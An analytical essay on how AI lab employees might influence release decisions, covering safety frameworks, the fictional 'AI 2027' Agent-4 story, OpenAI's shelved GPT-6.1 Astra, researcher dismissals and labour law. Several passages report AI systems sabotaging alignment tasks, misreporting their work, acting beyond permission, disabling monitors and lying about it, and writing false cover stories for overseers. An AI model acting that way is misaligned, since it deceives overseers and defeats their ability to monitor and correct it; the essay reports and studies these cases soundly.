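Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, researchers advise executives, who decide whether to release a new model. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to release the model, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Executives can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decision. In 2024, the committee gained the authority to delay launches, according to Peters in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*.

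The company's leadership also briefs that committee on the safety tests, so a researcher who thinks executives have played down her results can't count on the directors hearing about them. If they do hear, they have a strong duty to act. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on condition that its directors consider only its mission when they make safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). In principle, a director can't use the company's need for revenue as a reason to approve a dangerous release.

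Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee in charge of the policy, decided whether to go ahead. Researchers supplied the evidence, and other experts could comment on it. Before going ahead, the chief executive and the officer had to share the evidence and comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors. Staff could also report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so some of these details may have changed.

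OpenAI's formal limits depend on what a model can do. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, the company won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. Evidence that a model deceives people presumably matters most when the advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, a judgment on which reasonable people can disagree. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation for managing the most serious risks, but by August it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

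### The committee vote in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, a year after Kokotajlo left OpenAI. In it, a model called Agent-4 does most of the research at a company called OpenBrain. Safety researchers notice that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been putting part of its ability into sabotaging those tasks. Tools for reading its internal activity also pick up frequent signs of deception and AI takeover.

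The researchers ask the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to an older model. Executives are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks a memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. The researchers brief the committee, which votes on whether to slow down.

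In one of the story's endings, the committee carries on, the company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, researchers have time to confirm that Agent-4 is misaligned, and the company replaces it with models whose reasoning people can read.

OpenBrain's other employees do act together in the scenario, but over who runs the company. The White House considers replacing the chief executive and gives up the idea after intense protests from staff. This resembles what OpenAI's employees did in November 2023. The scenario doesn't include a joint refusal to work with Agent-4.

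Such a refusal could change the vote by reducing what the committee gains from continuing. Suppose six of the committee's ten members want to continue because they fear losing a two-month lead. If the people who operate Agent-4 refuse to work with it and the company needs three months to replace them, continuing would lose the lead anyway. Two of the six would have to change their minds to reverse the result. The refusal would also work without a leak, because it puts pressure on executives before the government gets involved. But the company might need only a week to replace these people, since Agent-4 could do much of their work.

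### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a smaller decision of this kind in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan. In tests, the model was less reliable than its predecessor at telling users what it had done. It sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

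Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work. She also described a trade-off, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model gave up less easily on hard tasks, which customers want. But a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also ignore a limit that someone set on purpose.

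It is unclear whether anyone had to push for this decision. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers flagged the behaviour during testing. Jain was explaining the company's decision rather than protesting against it, and press accounts don't name any employee who opposed the release or any executive who wanted it to go ahead. They also don't mention a petition, a threat to resign or a refusal to sign off the model.

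The public record therefore suggests ordinary procedure more than staff pressure, though pressure could still have contributed. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI was dealing with other incidents involving its agents, and Sam Altman had just called for slower development. It would have been embarrassing to release a model that had failed the company's own alignment tests.

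Shelving the model may also have done little harm to OpenAI's business. Businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work, so releasing the model could have lost OpenAI customers. The company kept the model and planned to find out what had gone wrong. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later.

The researchers may have been decisive even if nobody pressured the executives, because OpenAI would presumably have released the model if nobody had found the problem. Unlike leverage, this influence works only on executives who are willing to act on the evidence. To show that staff forced the decision, we would need records showing that executives saw the results, still wanted to release the model, and gave way when researchers objected. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thought that OpenAI deserved credit but that a private company shouldn't be the one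 to decide.

### What Korbak, Balesni and Wang were working on

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public on 1 October, three days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. All three had worked on the evidence behind such decisions.

Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and then co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and was among the first to notice that models could detect when people were testing them. Tomek Korbak had worked on alignment at Anthropic and co-written OpenAI's safety strategy.

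In the summer of 2026, Balesni and Korbak pressed OpenAI on two related matters, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for this, and Balesni posted it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written their own version. He said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt before he shared a copy without company secrets.

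Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so he was now involved in both matters.

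### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September, The Information reported that a new technique had made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but also harder to monitor. Pachocki called the report "confused", and within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal messages with him. Some of these chats were set to delete messages automatically.

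About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Korbak said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The two sides have since given these accounts:

| Subject | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reason | They repeatedly broke clear policies on sensitive information | The company used a pretext to punish safety work or contact with outside researchers |
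| Contact with outside researchers | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator | It was part of their jobs, and they followed the rules as they then stood |
| Signal | The company hadn't approved its use, but this wasn't the only reason | Deleting messages is a standard security practice |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself wasn't a problem | OpenAI told her this was the reason; she had asked the company to remove the access |
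| The leak to The Information | The dismissals followed an inquiry into it | They weren't the source and don't know who was |

Wang said she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. The researchers had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that nobody at OpenAI had ever asked them about it. Greenblatt also denied leaking confidential information.

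Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a "pattern of misconduct", but it hasn't published the details. It may have legal reasons, and it may know something the three left out. The three say they never received a written explanation. It would help to see the policies that applied that summer, the permissions Balesni says he received, and how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal.

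In 2024 OpenAI had already fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety, for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. This may explain why many people outside OpenAI believed the three researchers in 2026, but it isn't evidence of what the three did.

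### The letter and the response

The three researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. They were appealing to the bodies that review safety decisions, and they didn't ask for their jobs back. They asked OpenAI to:

- keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to cut METR's access
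- preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and avoid developments that would reduce it further
- support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, with written rules on how they may work together

They also wanted OpenAI to share the letter widely among its staff. A research leader replied in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. But thezvi pointed out that the company would have said it agreed whether or not it did. He thought clear rules on working with outsiders would be an early test of its sincerity.

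Korbak said the three had heard from former colleagues who said they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Public support came mainly from people who had already left. Pamela Mishkin, who had announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, told employees at all the AI companies that they could lose their jobs at any moment. She wrote that "now is a great time to pace" and suggested a long lunch. This was at least partly a joke, and there is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI stopped work.

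Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company. This partly meets the letter's first request, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. METR had by then hired Greenblatt. OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task, and in one of them GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

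The researchers' explanations became less certain. Balesni said part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation, along with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really going on.

### The dispute over unreleased models

By late November, the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI was about whether some models should ever be released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, more than two dozen sources familiar with the debate said that many employees at both companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Researchers had found these models difficult or impossible to contain in some tests. Some models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false "cover story" for the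 people monitoring them.

The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to use future frontier models only inside the companies and give outsiders products built with them. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with the danger, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

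"Many" is hard to interpret here. Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 employees between them in July, so two dozen people would be less than 0.2% of the staff, and some of the sources may not work there. They could still be right about their colleagues' views, but nobody has published a survey of those views. Their anonymity also limits their leverage, as it does for people who sign a letter without their names.

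OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when this was expensive, and pointed out that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company. That is a good objection to internal-only use, because a model with access to a company's computers could do damage even if no customers used it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

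Safety researchers could also lose influence if a company uses models internally without releasing them. OpenAI promised to publish its safety findings with each frontier release. That promise doesn't cover a model it never releases, and researchers lose the deadline at which executives most need their reports.

Two members of Congress responded to the article. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. At a hearing, employees who have complained anonymously could give evidence under their own names. Until then, the complaints mainly add to outside pressure on the companies, which don't yet face an organised demand from their staff.

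### Refusing to sign off a safety report

Safety researchers could make such a demand when the company needs their work to release a model. For example, the people who tested the model could refuse to sign its safety report until the company fixes a problem. In the bargaining condition, the company's loss L would be the delay while it finds someone else to finish the report.

Suppose eight researchers do this, the company needs three weeks to replace them, and each week of delay costs it $50 million. L is then $150 million. If the researchers want two more weeks of testing, conceding costs $100 million, and management should agree if it thinks the chance that they will keep refusing is more than 67%. If they want a 13-week delay, conceding would cost $650 million, more than the company could lose from the refusal.

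Publicity could change this. If news of the refusal would lose the company another $600 million in business, L rises to $750 million and the researchers could win the longer delay at 87%. But they may not be allowed to tell anyone. The next section covers how far the law protects them if they do.

Neither company's framework, in the versions described above, gives an individual researcher a veto. At OpenAI, executives could ask the Safety Advisory Group to review an incomplete report, or could reject the group's advice. But the directors might ask why eight names were missing, and under the restructuring agreement, haste would not be an acceptable answer. A refusal might achieve most by making sure the board hears about a disagreement that executives would prefer to settle themselves.

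### Withholding expertise

Companies also need safety researchers to repair models. OpenAI had to find out why GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at staying within limits, and Korbak had worked on why monitorability had dropped in Astra-class models. If only a few researchers can do this work and a faulty model is delaying a product, management has a commercial reason to keep those researchers happy.

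But withholding this work could backfire, because the company may release the same model with fewer safeguards.

To illustrate when refusing to work is worthwhile, suppose that a new model has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident if safety staff do their usual work, and a 5% chance if they refuse and the company releases it anyway. If h is the chance that their refusal makes the company cancel the release, the risk after refusing is 5% × (1 − h), which is below 2% only when h is above 60%. Safety researchers who doubt that the company would stop therefore have a good reason to keep working, and executives probably know this.

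Safety researchers can avoid some of this problem by choosing what to withhold. They might keep looking for faults and reporting them, but refuse to write the argument that the model is ready for release. The company would then have all the evidence but would need someone else to defend its decision.

### Informing evaluators and colleagues

Outside evaluators give researchers a way to pass on evidence without going to the press. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems and offices, and told its own employees to share information with them. An Anthropic researcher who thinks a report has left something out can now tell METR's staff, who don't depend on Anthropic's executives for their jobs.

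Anthropic made an exception for the design of its models because it thought leaks about it were especially likely. That is understandable, but a new design could make a model harder to monitor. Unless METR can detect the change from the model's behaviour, it may not learn of the decision that worries researchers most. At OpenAI, employees may now hesitate to use even the permitted channels, since Korbak believes he lost his job over the way he talked to METR.

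Joint action also requires researchers to tell their colleagues what they found, because people can't object to a test result they have never seen. Secrecy makes this difficult. If only 24 people can read about a fault, as in the channel where Balesni posted Greenblatt's proposal, a petition that describes it can start with at most 24 signatures, so an engineer who would sign only after 50 others had will never sign. Organisers could instead ask for something that reveals less, such as a promise that everyone who worked on a model may read its safety report before release.

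### Small teams and ambiguous evidence

A company can build a more capable model without its safety team, at least for a time. OpenAI kept releasing models after it dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after dismissing Korbak, Balesni and Wang. So safety researchers need support from the engineers who train and run models, as they would in a pact between companies.

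Those engineers may be hard to persuade, because a test rarely proves that a model is misaligned. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden problem, and a test flags 80% of these models but also 20% of the rest. Of 1,000 models, the test correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 180, so a flagged model has about a 31% chance of having the problem.

A researcher might want to stop at a 20% chance, while an executive might be willing to continue until it reaches 50%. They could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the release. If a second test with the same accuracy also gave a warning, and its errors were independent of the first test's, the chance would rise to 64% and both would want to stop. An evaluator can therefore add a lot by running a new test. Fifty more signatures from people who have read the same result add no new evidence about the model, although they make it harder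 for the company to refuse.

A minimum test score would help staff at different companies refuse the same thing. It would also reduce this ambiguity if researchers and engineers set it before they saw the results. Executives couldn't then dismiss the objection as a reaction to one alarming example. The group would need to decide who runs the test, since a company could make a model pass by choosing easier tasks.

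## What the law protects when employees refuse work or organise

Safety researchers who refuse to sign a report risk being fired. In the United States, their legal protection depends mainly on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which covers most private-sector employees whether or not they have a union.

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", which lawyers call protected concerted activity. An employer who punishes them for it commits an unfair labour practice. The employee then has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, whose general counsel decides whether to prosecute. She can't sue under the Act herself. If she wins, the Board can order the company to take her back and pay her lost wages, but it can't fine the company.

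### Walking out without a union

The leading case on unorganised workers is the Supreme Court's *Labor Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962). Several machinists at a Baltimore machine shop had complained about the cold. On an extraordinarily cold day in January 1959, seven of them left without permission, and the company fired them.

The company argued that the men had made no specific demand and had broken a rule against leaving work without the foreman's permission. The Supreme Court held that neither point removed their legal protection. Because they had no union or representative, the Court wrote, "they had to speak for themselves as best they could". More than three years after the walkout, it upheld the Board's order to reinstate them.

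Alexander is therefore right that AI researchers don't need an official union. In Astral Codex Ten, he suggests that two employees behind a sign saying "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough. The sign isn't necessary either, but their cause must be one that the Act covers.

### Causes outside the workplace

In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), a company had stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter. The newsletter opposed adding a "right-to-work" law, which limits unions' power to collect fees, to the Texas constitution, and criticised a president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The company argued that it had no power over either matter. The Supreme Court ruled that employees may also try to improve their lot "through channels outside the immediate employee-employer relationship". The minimum wage counted even though Eastex's own staff earned more, partly because, as the National Labor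 Relations Board had reasoned, it influences higher wages too.

The Court added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees to be protected. The July 2026 letter on pacing automated AI development has a fair claim to protection, because automation threatens the signers' jobs. That claim is much harder to make for the February letter on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

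Two health care disputes show how fine the line can be between protesting about working conditions and protesting on behalf of others. In 1980 a federal appeals court protected a nurse whose hospital had fired her over a report that criticised, among other things, staff shortages. In 2004 the Labor Board refused to protect nursing home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, on the grounds that they were worried about the residents rather than their own working conditions. An AI researcher who fears for the public is closer to the nursing home employees.

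Employees can also lose legal protection by publicly criticising their company's products. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Staff who publicly call a model dangerous would be safer if they connected the warning to a demand about their own work.

### Supervisors and managers

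The Act doesn't protect supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, fire, promote, discipline or assign work to other employees, or whose recommendations on these matters carry weight. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managerial employees, who form and carry out company policy. In 1980 the Court put the professors at Yeshiva University in this group, because they largely controlled what the university taught and to whom.

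The Act almost certainly doesn't protect a frontier company's chief scientist, or most people who lead a safety team and decide its members' pay. It probably does protect a researcher who designs experiments but manages nobody. In the Yeshiva case, the Court said that professionals don't become managers merely by using their judgement on assigned projects. It also accepted that engineers who lead project teams can still be employees, so a job title like "research lead" doesn't determine whether someone is protected.

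This leaves some of the people with the most leverage unprotected. The directors and vice presidents who openly signed Google's April 2026 letter probably could not have complained to the Labor Board if Google had fired them for signing. Alexander's dozen top researchers would each need to check whether anyone reports to them.

### Replacement and dangerous workplaces

Even lawful strikers can lose their places for a time. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court said that an employer may hire permanent replacements to keep its business running and needn't dismiss them when the strike ends. The strikers remain employees, though, and the company must offer them suitable vacancies as they arise. A company can't permanently replace workers who strike over an unfair labour practice. Alexander therefore slightly overstates the danger in warning that companies can replace strikers and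 then fire them because their jobs are taken.

Section 502 of the Act adds a narrow protection for employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their place of employment. The law doesn't treat such a stoppage as a strike. In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court required objective evidence of the danger as well as an honest fear of it.

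Section 502 doesn't cover most AI safety disputes because it applies only to dangers "at the place of employment." It might cover researchers who left a laboratory after a toxic leak, but it wouldn't cover those who left because they thought a model could help someone make a weapon, since that danger would be just as great for people outside the workplace.

### Three possible refusals

| Refusal | Is it protected? | What the company could probably do |
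|---|---|---|
| Full strike over staffing of the safety team | Probably, if linked to workload or duties | Replace the strikers, but not fire them |
| Full strike against training a model thought dangerous to the public | Probably not | Fire them |
| Refusal of one task while drawing full pay | Very unlikely, whatever the cause | Discipline or fire them |

In the first case, the organisers should describe the problem as a matter of working conditions. If eight people are doing a twenty-person testing job and working every weekend, they have an ordinary complaint about staffing. If they say only that the public deserves more testing, the company can compare them to the nursing home staff.

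The second group could strengthen its position by adding a workplace demand, for example about the jobs the model would automate. The company would argue that the demand was an afterthought. Alexander accepts that the destruction of the world probably doesn't count as a change in working conditions, because it would be just as bad for everybody else. But he says staff can strike anyway and lose only their protection against being fired.

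In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to let a federal court halt a boycott by dockworkers, who wouldn't load goods for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. The federal limits on injunctions in labour disputes applied even though the boycott was political. California law protects employees who are fired for refusing to break the law, and whistleblower statutes protect some individuals who report dangers. But training a model is usually legal even if employees consider it reckless, so the California law usually wouldn't protect those who refuse to do it.

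Since the mid-20th century, the US National Labor Relations Board has generally held that employees can't choose which duties to do while collecting full pay. In 1983 it refused to protect nursing aides who wouldn't cover an unstaffed section of their nursing home but kept doing their other work. In May 2026 it ruled that a factory worker's resistance to compulsory overtime was unprotected, according to Bloomberg Law's *GE Appliances Legally Terminated Worker Opposing OT, NLRB Rules* (2026). The overtime case concerned one person, so it is weaker evidence about a group.

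Refusing one task is legally riskier than striking, although it looks less drastic and the employee loses no pay. The nine Google engineers who refused to build the air gap in 2018 chose the form of protest with the least legal protection, and they won because Google decided not to fight them. They would have been legally safer if they had stopped all work over a grievance about their jobs. However, the Board doesn't protect a series of short, planned strikes, such as stopping work for an hour every afternoon.

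### The staff pact and antitrust law

Alexander claims that negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies, so workers could agree to slow research "even when executives' hands are tied". If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to build a looped transformer, a court could treat this as competitors agreeing to limit their products, which the Sherman Act of 1890 may forbid. Workers have an exemption under the Clayton Act of 1914, which declares that human labour is not a commodity. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court exempted unions that act in their own interest and don't combine with non-labour groups.

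*Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945) shows how a union can lose its antitrust exemption. New York's electrical workers' union had agreements under which contractors bought equipment only from local manufacturers that employed its members, and those manufacturers sold in the city only to contractors that also employed them. Outside manufacturers lost the New York market and prices rose. The Court accepted that the union could have pursued much of this alone, to get its members more work and better pay, but held that it broke the law by joining with the businesses. In 1965 the Court added that a union can forfeit the exemption by agreeing with one group of employers on the terms it will impose on others.

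A pact is therefore safest when executives have no part in it. Staff at different companies could share information and then separately press their own employers over their own working conditions. If Sam Altman encouraged OpenAI's organisers to make the pact, the case would look more like *Allen Bradley*. This makes Alexander's argument weakest when executives want a deal they can't legally make themselves, which is the situation he finds most useful.

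He partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says his example may "straddle the border of legality" depending on how much it resembles a "nod-and-wink deal" between the chief executives. The condition that workers act in their own interest is also a problem, because a pact to protect the public might not meet it, though a pact against automating the signers' jobs fits it well. No court seems to have ruled on a pact quite like this.

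Alexander also expects any penalties to be weak. They may be, but the Sherman Act lets a business claim three times its losses, so a proven loss of $50 million could become a claim for $150 million. A company would find it awkward to sue researchers it wanted to keep, but a customer or a smaller rival would have less reason to hold back.

Section 7 also doesn't entitle organisers to tell a competitor's employees about secret designs. Executives couldn't run or fund an "OpenAI Research Council", even if they liked the idea, because the Act bans employer-dominated labour organisations and counts informal bodies that deal with management over working conditions as labour organisations.

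### The Labor Board in 2026

These protections also depend on who runs the Labor Board. The president appoints its members, and for nearly a year it had too few to issue decisions, according to Vedder's *2026 NLRB Enforcement Priorities*. It now has a 3–1 Republican majority, the law firm Jackson Lewis reports. The Board by custom overturns precedent only with three votes, and the appointment of James Macy on 17 August 2026 supplied the third vote (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Watch This Space*, 2026).

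On 23 September 2026 the Board returned to its 2020 test for misconduct during protected activity, according to National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for September 2026* (2026). If a company punishes an engineer for swearing at a manager while complaining with colleagues about staffing, the general counsel must first show that the protest was a reason for the punishment. The company can still win by showing that it would have punished the same behaviour without any protest. Under the standard the Board adopted in 2023, the outcome depended on how bad the outburst was and where it happened.

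This helps a company that has broad rules and enforces them consistently. If OpenAI can show that it always fires people for a certain kind of breach, an employee who committed it while organising will struggle to get her job back. Bloomberg Law's *New Labor Board Backs Hospital Firing Despite Protected Activity* (2026) reports that in March the Board applied the same test and reversed a judge's finding that a hospital had invented reasons to fire a union supporter. But according to an NLRB decision summary (2026), a court upheld the finding against a company that fired an employee for making and sharing a spreadsheet of salaries, rejecting the company's "shifting explanations".

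The general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants further changes. Carey (2026), in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, listed seven positions she had already taken against recent precedents and more that she intended to take. Several matter to AI employees:

- A 2023 ruling restricts severance agreements that require broad silence from departing workers, which was the complaint about OpenAI's exit terms in 2024. She has asked the Board to overrule it.
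- Another 2023 ruling made it easier to count one person's complaint as joint action. She wants the Board to revisit it, which could hurt an employee who speaks up before any colleague has openly joined her.
- A third requires an employer to recognise a union that claims majority support or promptly ask for an election. She wants employers to be able to decline and leave the union to seek the election.

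The existing rulings remain in force until the Board changes them. By late August, Carey's office had also completed investigations in 9,247 of the cases pending when she took office in January, more than halving that backlog. Faster investigations help employees with a strong case, since delay mainly benefits the company that fired them.

Temporary court orders have become harder to get while a case is pending. On 18 September a federal appeals court refused to order an employer to resume bargaining with a union during a case, because a general loss of support for the union wasn't irreparable harm. Organisers often argue that such a loss is irreparable when they ask a court to reinstate a fired colleague quickly.

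Alexander thinks OpenAI would have had to be more careful about dismissing the three safety researchers in October if its staff had a union. A recognised union can demand information about a dismissal. But under another ruling of 23 September, according to National Law Review, employers needn't hand over legally privileged reports by outside lawyers, however much the union needs them.

### UK recognition and trade disputes

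DeepMind's London staff have a different route to union recognition, through the Central Arbitration Committee. Under the older rules, a union needed a majority of the votes in a recognition ballot and the support of at least 40% of all the workers it sought to represent, or 480 people in an office of 1,200. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for removing the 40% requirement.

Recognition by this route gives a union the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind is therefore right that the law wouldn't force it to bargain over military contracts, though it could agree to.

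Union organisers in the UK are normally liable for persuading workers to break their employment contracts by striking. The law lifts that liability only for a trade dispute, which must be between workers and their own employer and relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. The union must also ballot its members and give notice. A strike solely to make Google leave the Pentagon contract would probably not qualify as a trade dispute, and a court could stop it.

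A 1977 case suggests a way around the problem. A broadcasting union threatened to block the BBC's transmission of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid, and the Court of Appeal held that this wasn't a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, said it could have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. This is very close to the right of refusal that DeepMind's organisers want. Parliament has since tightened the definition of a trade dispute, so a judge would ask whether the demand was mainly about the employees' contracts or the war.

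UK law is also less suited to Alexander's pact. DeepMind staff can't lawfully strike to support employees in a dispute with another company. British workers who strike without a union and a ballot also have much weaker protection than the seven American machinists had when they walked out on the spot.

### Google's dismissals in 2019 and 2024

These rights can take a long time to enforce, as Google's record shows. In November 2019 it fired four employees who had been active in protests and organising, and accused them of breaking its data security rules. The next month it fired Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer, after she wrote a browser notification telling colleagues about their right to organise.

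In December 2020 the Labor Board's prosecutors alleged that Google had illegally fired Spiers and one of the four, Laurence Berland. They later took up the cases of the other three. A hearing opened in August 2021, 21 months after the first dismissals, and in the meantime Google had been without five of its most active organisers. The case doesn't appear to have produced a Board ruling on whether the firings were lawful.

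The second, much larger group of dismissals followed sit-ins that workers held over Project Nimbus at Google's New York and Sunnyvale offices on 16 April 2024. Google fired about 28 people that week and more later. The total is disputed, and HR NEWS attributes the figure of about 50 to the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid. Google said that everyone it dismissed had been "directly and definitively involved in disruption inside our buildings". Some of the fired workers replied that many of them had never entered the offices.

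The workers took their case to the Labor Board at the end of April 2024. Two and a half years later, nobody had publicly reported an outcome. Their case has two weaknesses. A foreign government's cloud contract is only distantly related to their own working conditions, and since 1939 the Supreme Court has denied protection to strikers who occupy an employer's property. The rule on occupations wouldn't apply to any workers who were fired for a sit-in they didn't join.

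Google could weaken the organising without winning either case. An employee who saw five colleagues leave in 2019 and at least 28 in 2024 could reasonably decide not to sign the next petition, however the Board eventually ruled.

### The guards at AI company offices

Security guards at AI companies' offices organised in a more traditional way, through a union. On 2 September 2026 the union announced that about 14,000 security officers in California had authorised a strike (The News International, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026). The officers guard companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but work for contractors such as Allied Universal and Securitas. Only about 80 guards and union representatives attended the rally described in *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage* (Jones, 2026).

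The guards are easy to replace. Californian guards earned a median of $20.09 an hour, and the industry's turnover reached 91.6% in 2024, according to research cited in World Journal's *灣區科技巨頭保全明晨擬罷工 全加州1.4萬人最後協商*. The employers first offered a 25-cent raise (Stand for Security's *Union security officers rally in downtown San Francisco* (2026)). They later proposed 65 cents over two years, while the union wanted a path to $30 an hour and family health insurance.

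So the guards relied heavily on the law. Their union accused employers of bargaining in bad faith and retaliating against workers, and called the action an unfair labour practice strike. If the Labor Board agreed, the contractors couldn't permanently replace the strikers. The union gave 72 hours' notice, and on 18 September thousands walked out, according to KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026).

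Allied Universal's unionised workers had already disrupted Anthropic without striking. In late August, Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days after Allied Universal warned of a strike. The union said it hadn't called one or even held a vote, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. Anthropic found the threat credible because the union was in the middle of contract talks and could organise a strike. No group of AI researchers has yet given management the same reason to plan for one.

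### Protection from law and from scarcity

The law adds little to the cost of firing the most sought-after researchers, because the Board subtracts what they earned elsewhere from any back pay it awards. If a company illegally fired twelve researchers who each earned $400,000 a year, and each found a job that paid as much after three months, it would owe them about $1.2 million in total. In the earlier example, losing the same twelve people cost the company $360 million, 300 times as much.

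If the Board also made the company replace $5 million of unvested shares that each researcher lost, the bill would rise to $61.2 million. It is uncertain how much of this the researchers could recover, and Carey wants the Board to reconsider the 2022 ruling that widened compensation for financial losses.

Alexander is therefore right that a dozen star researchers are protected mainly by their scarcity, especially if several are supervisors with no legal protection. But scarcity protects people only while management wants their particular skills, as OpenAI's October dismissals suggest.

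The law matters much more to an ordinary engineer deciding whether to be the fortieth person to sign a petition about working hours. The company could replace her in a month, so her main protection is that firing her for signing would be illegal. If that protection persuades her to sign, her signature may encourage others to do the same.

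## Whether automating research removes employees' power

Star researchers could become easier to replace if AI systems learn to do their work. A walkout hurts a company only to the extent that it needs the people who leave. If AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could take over most of a team's work, L in the bargaining condition would fall, and a threat to walk out that works today might fail in a few years.

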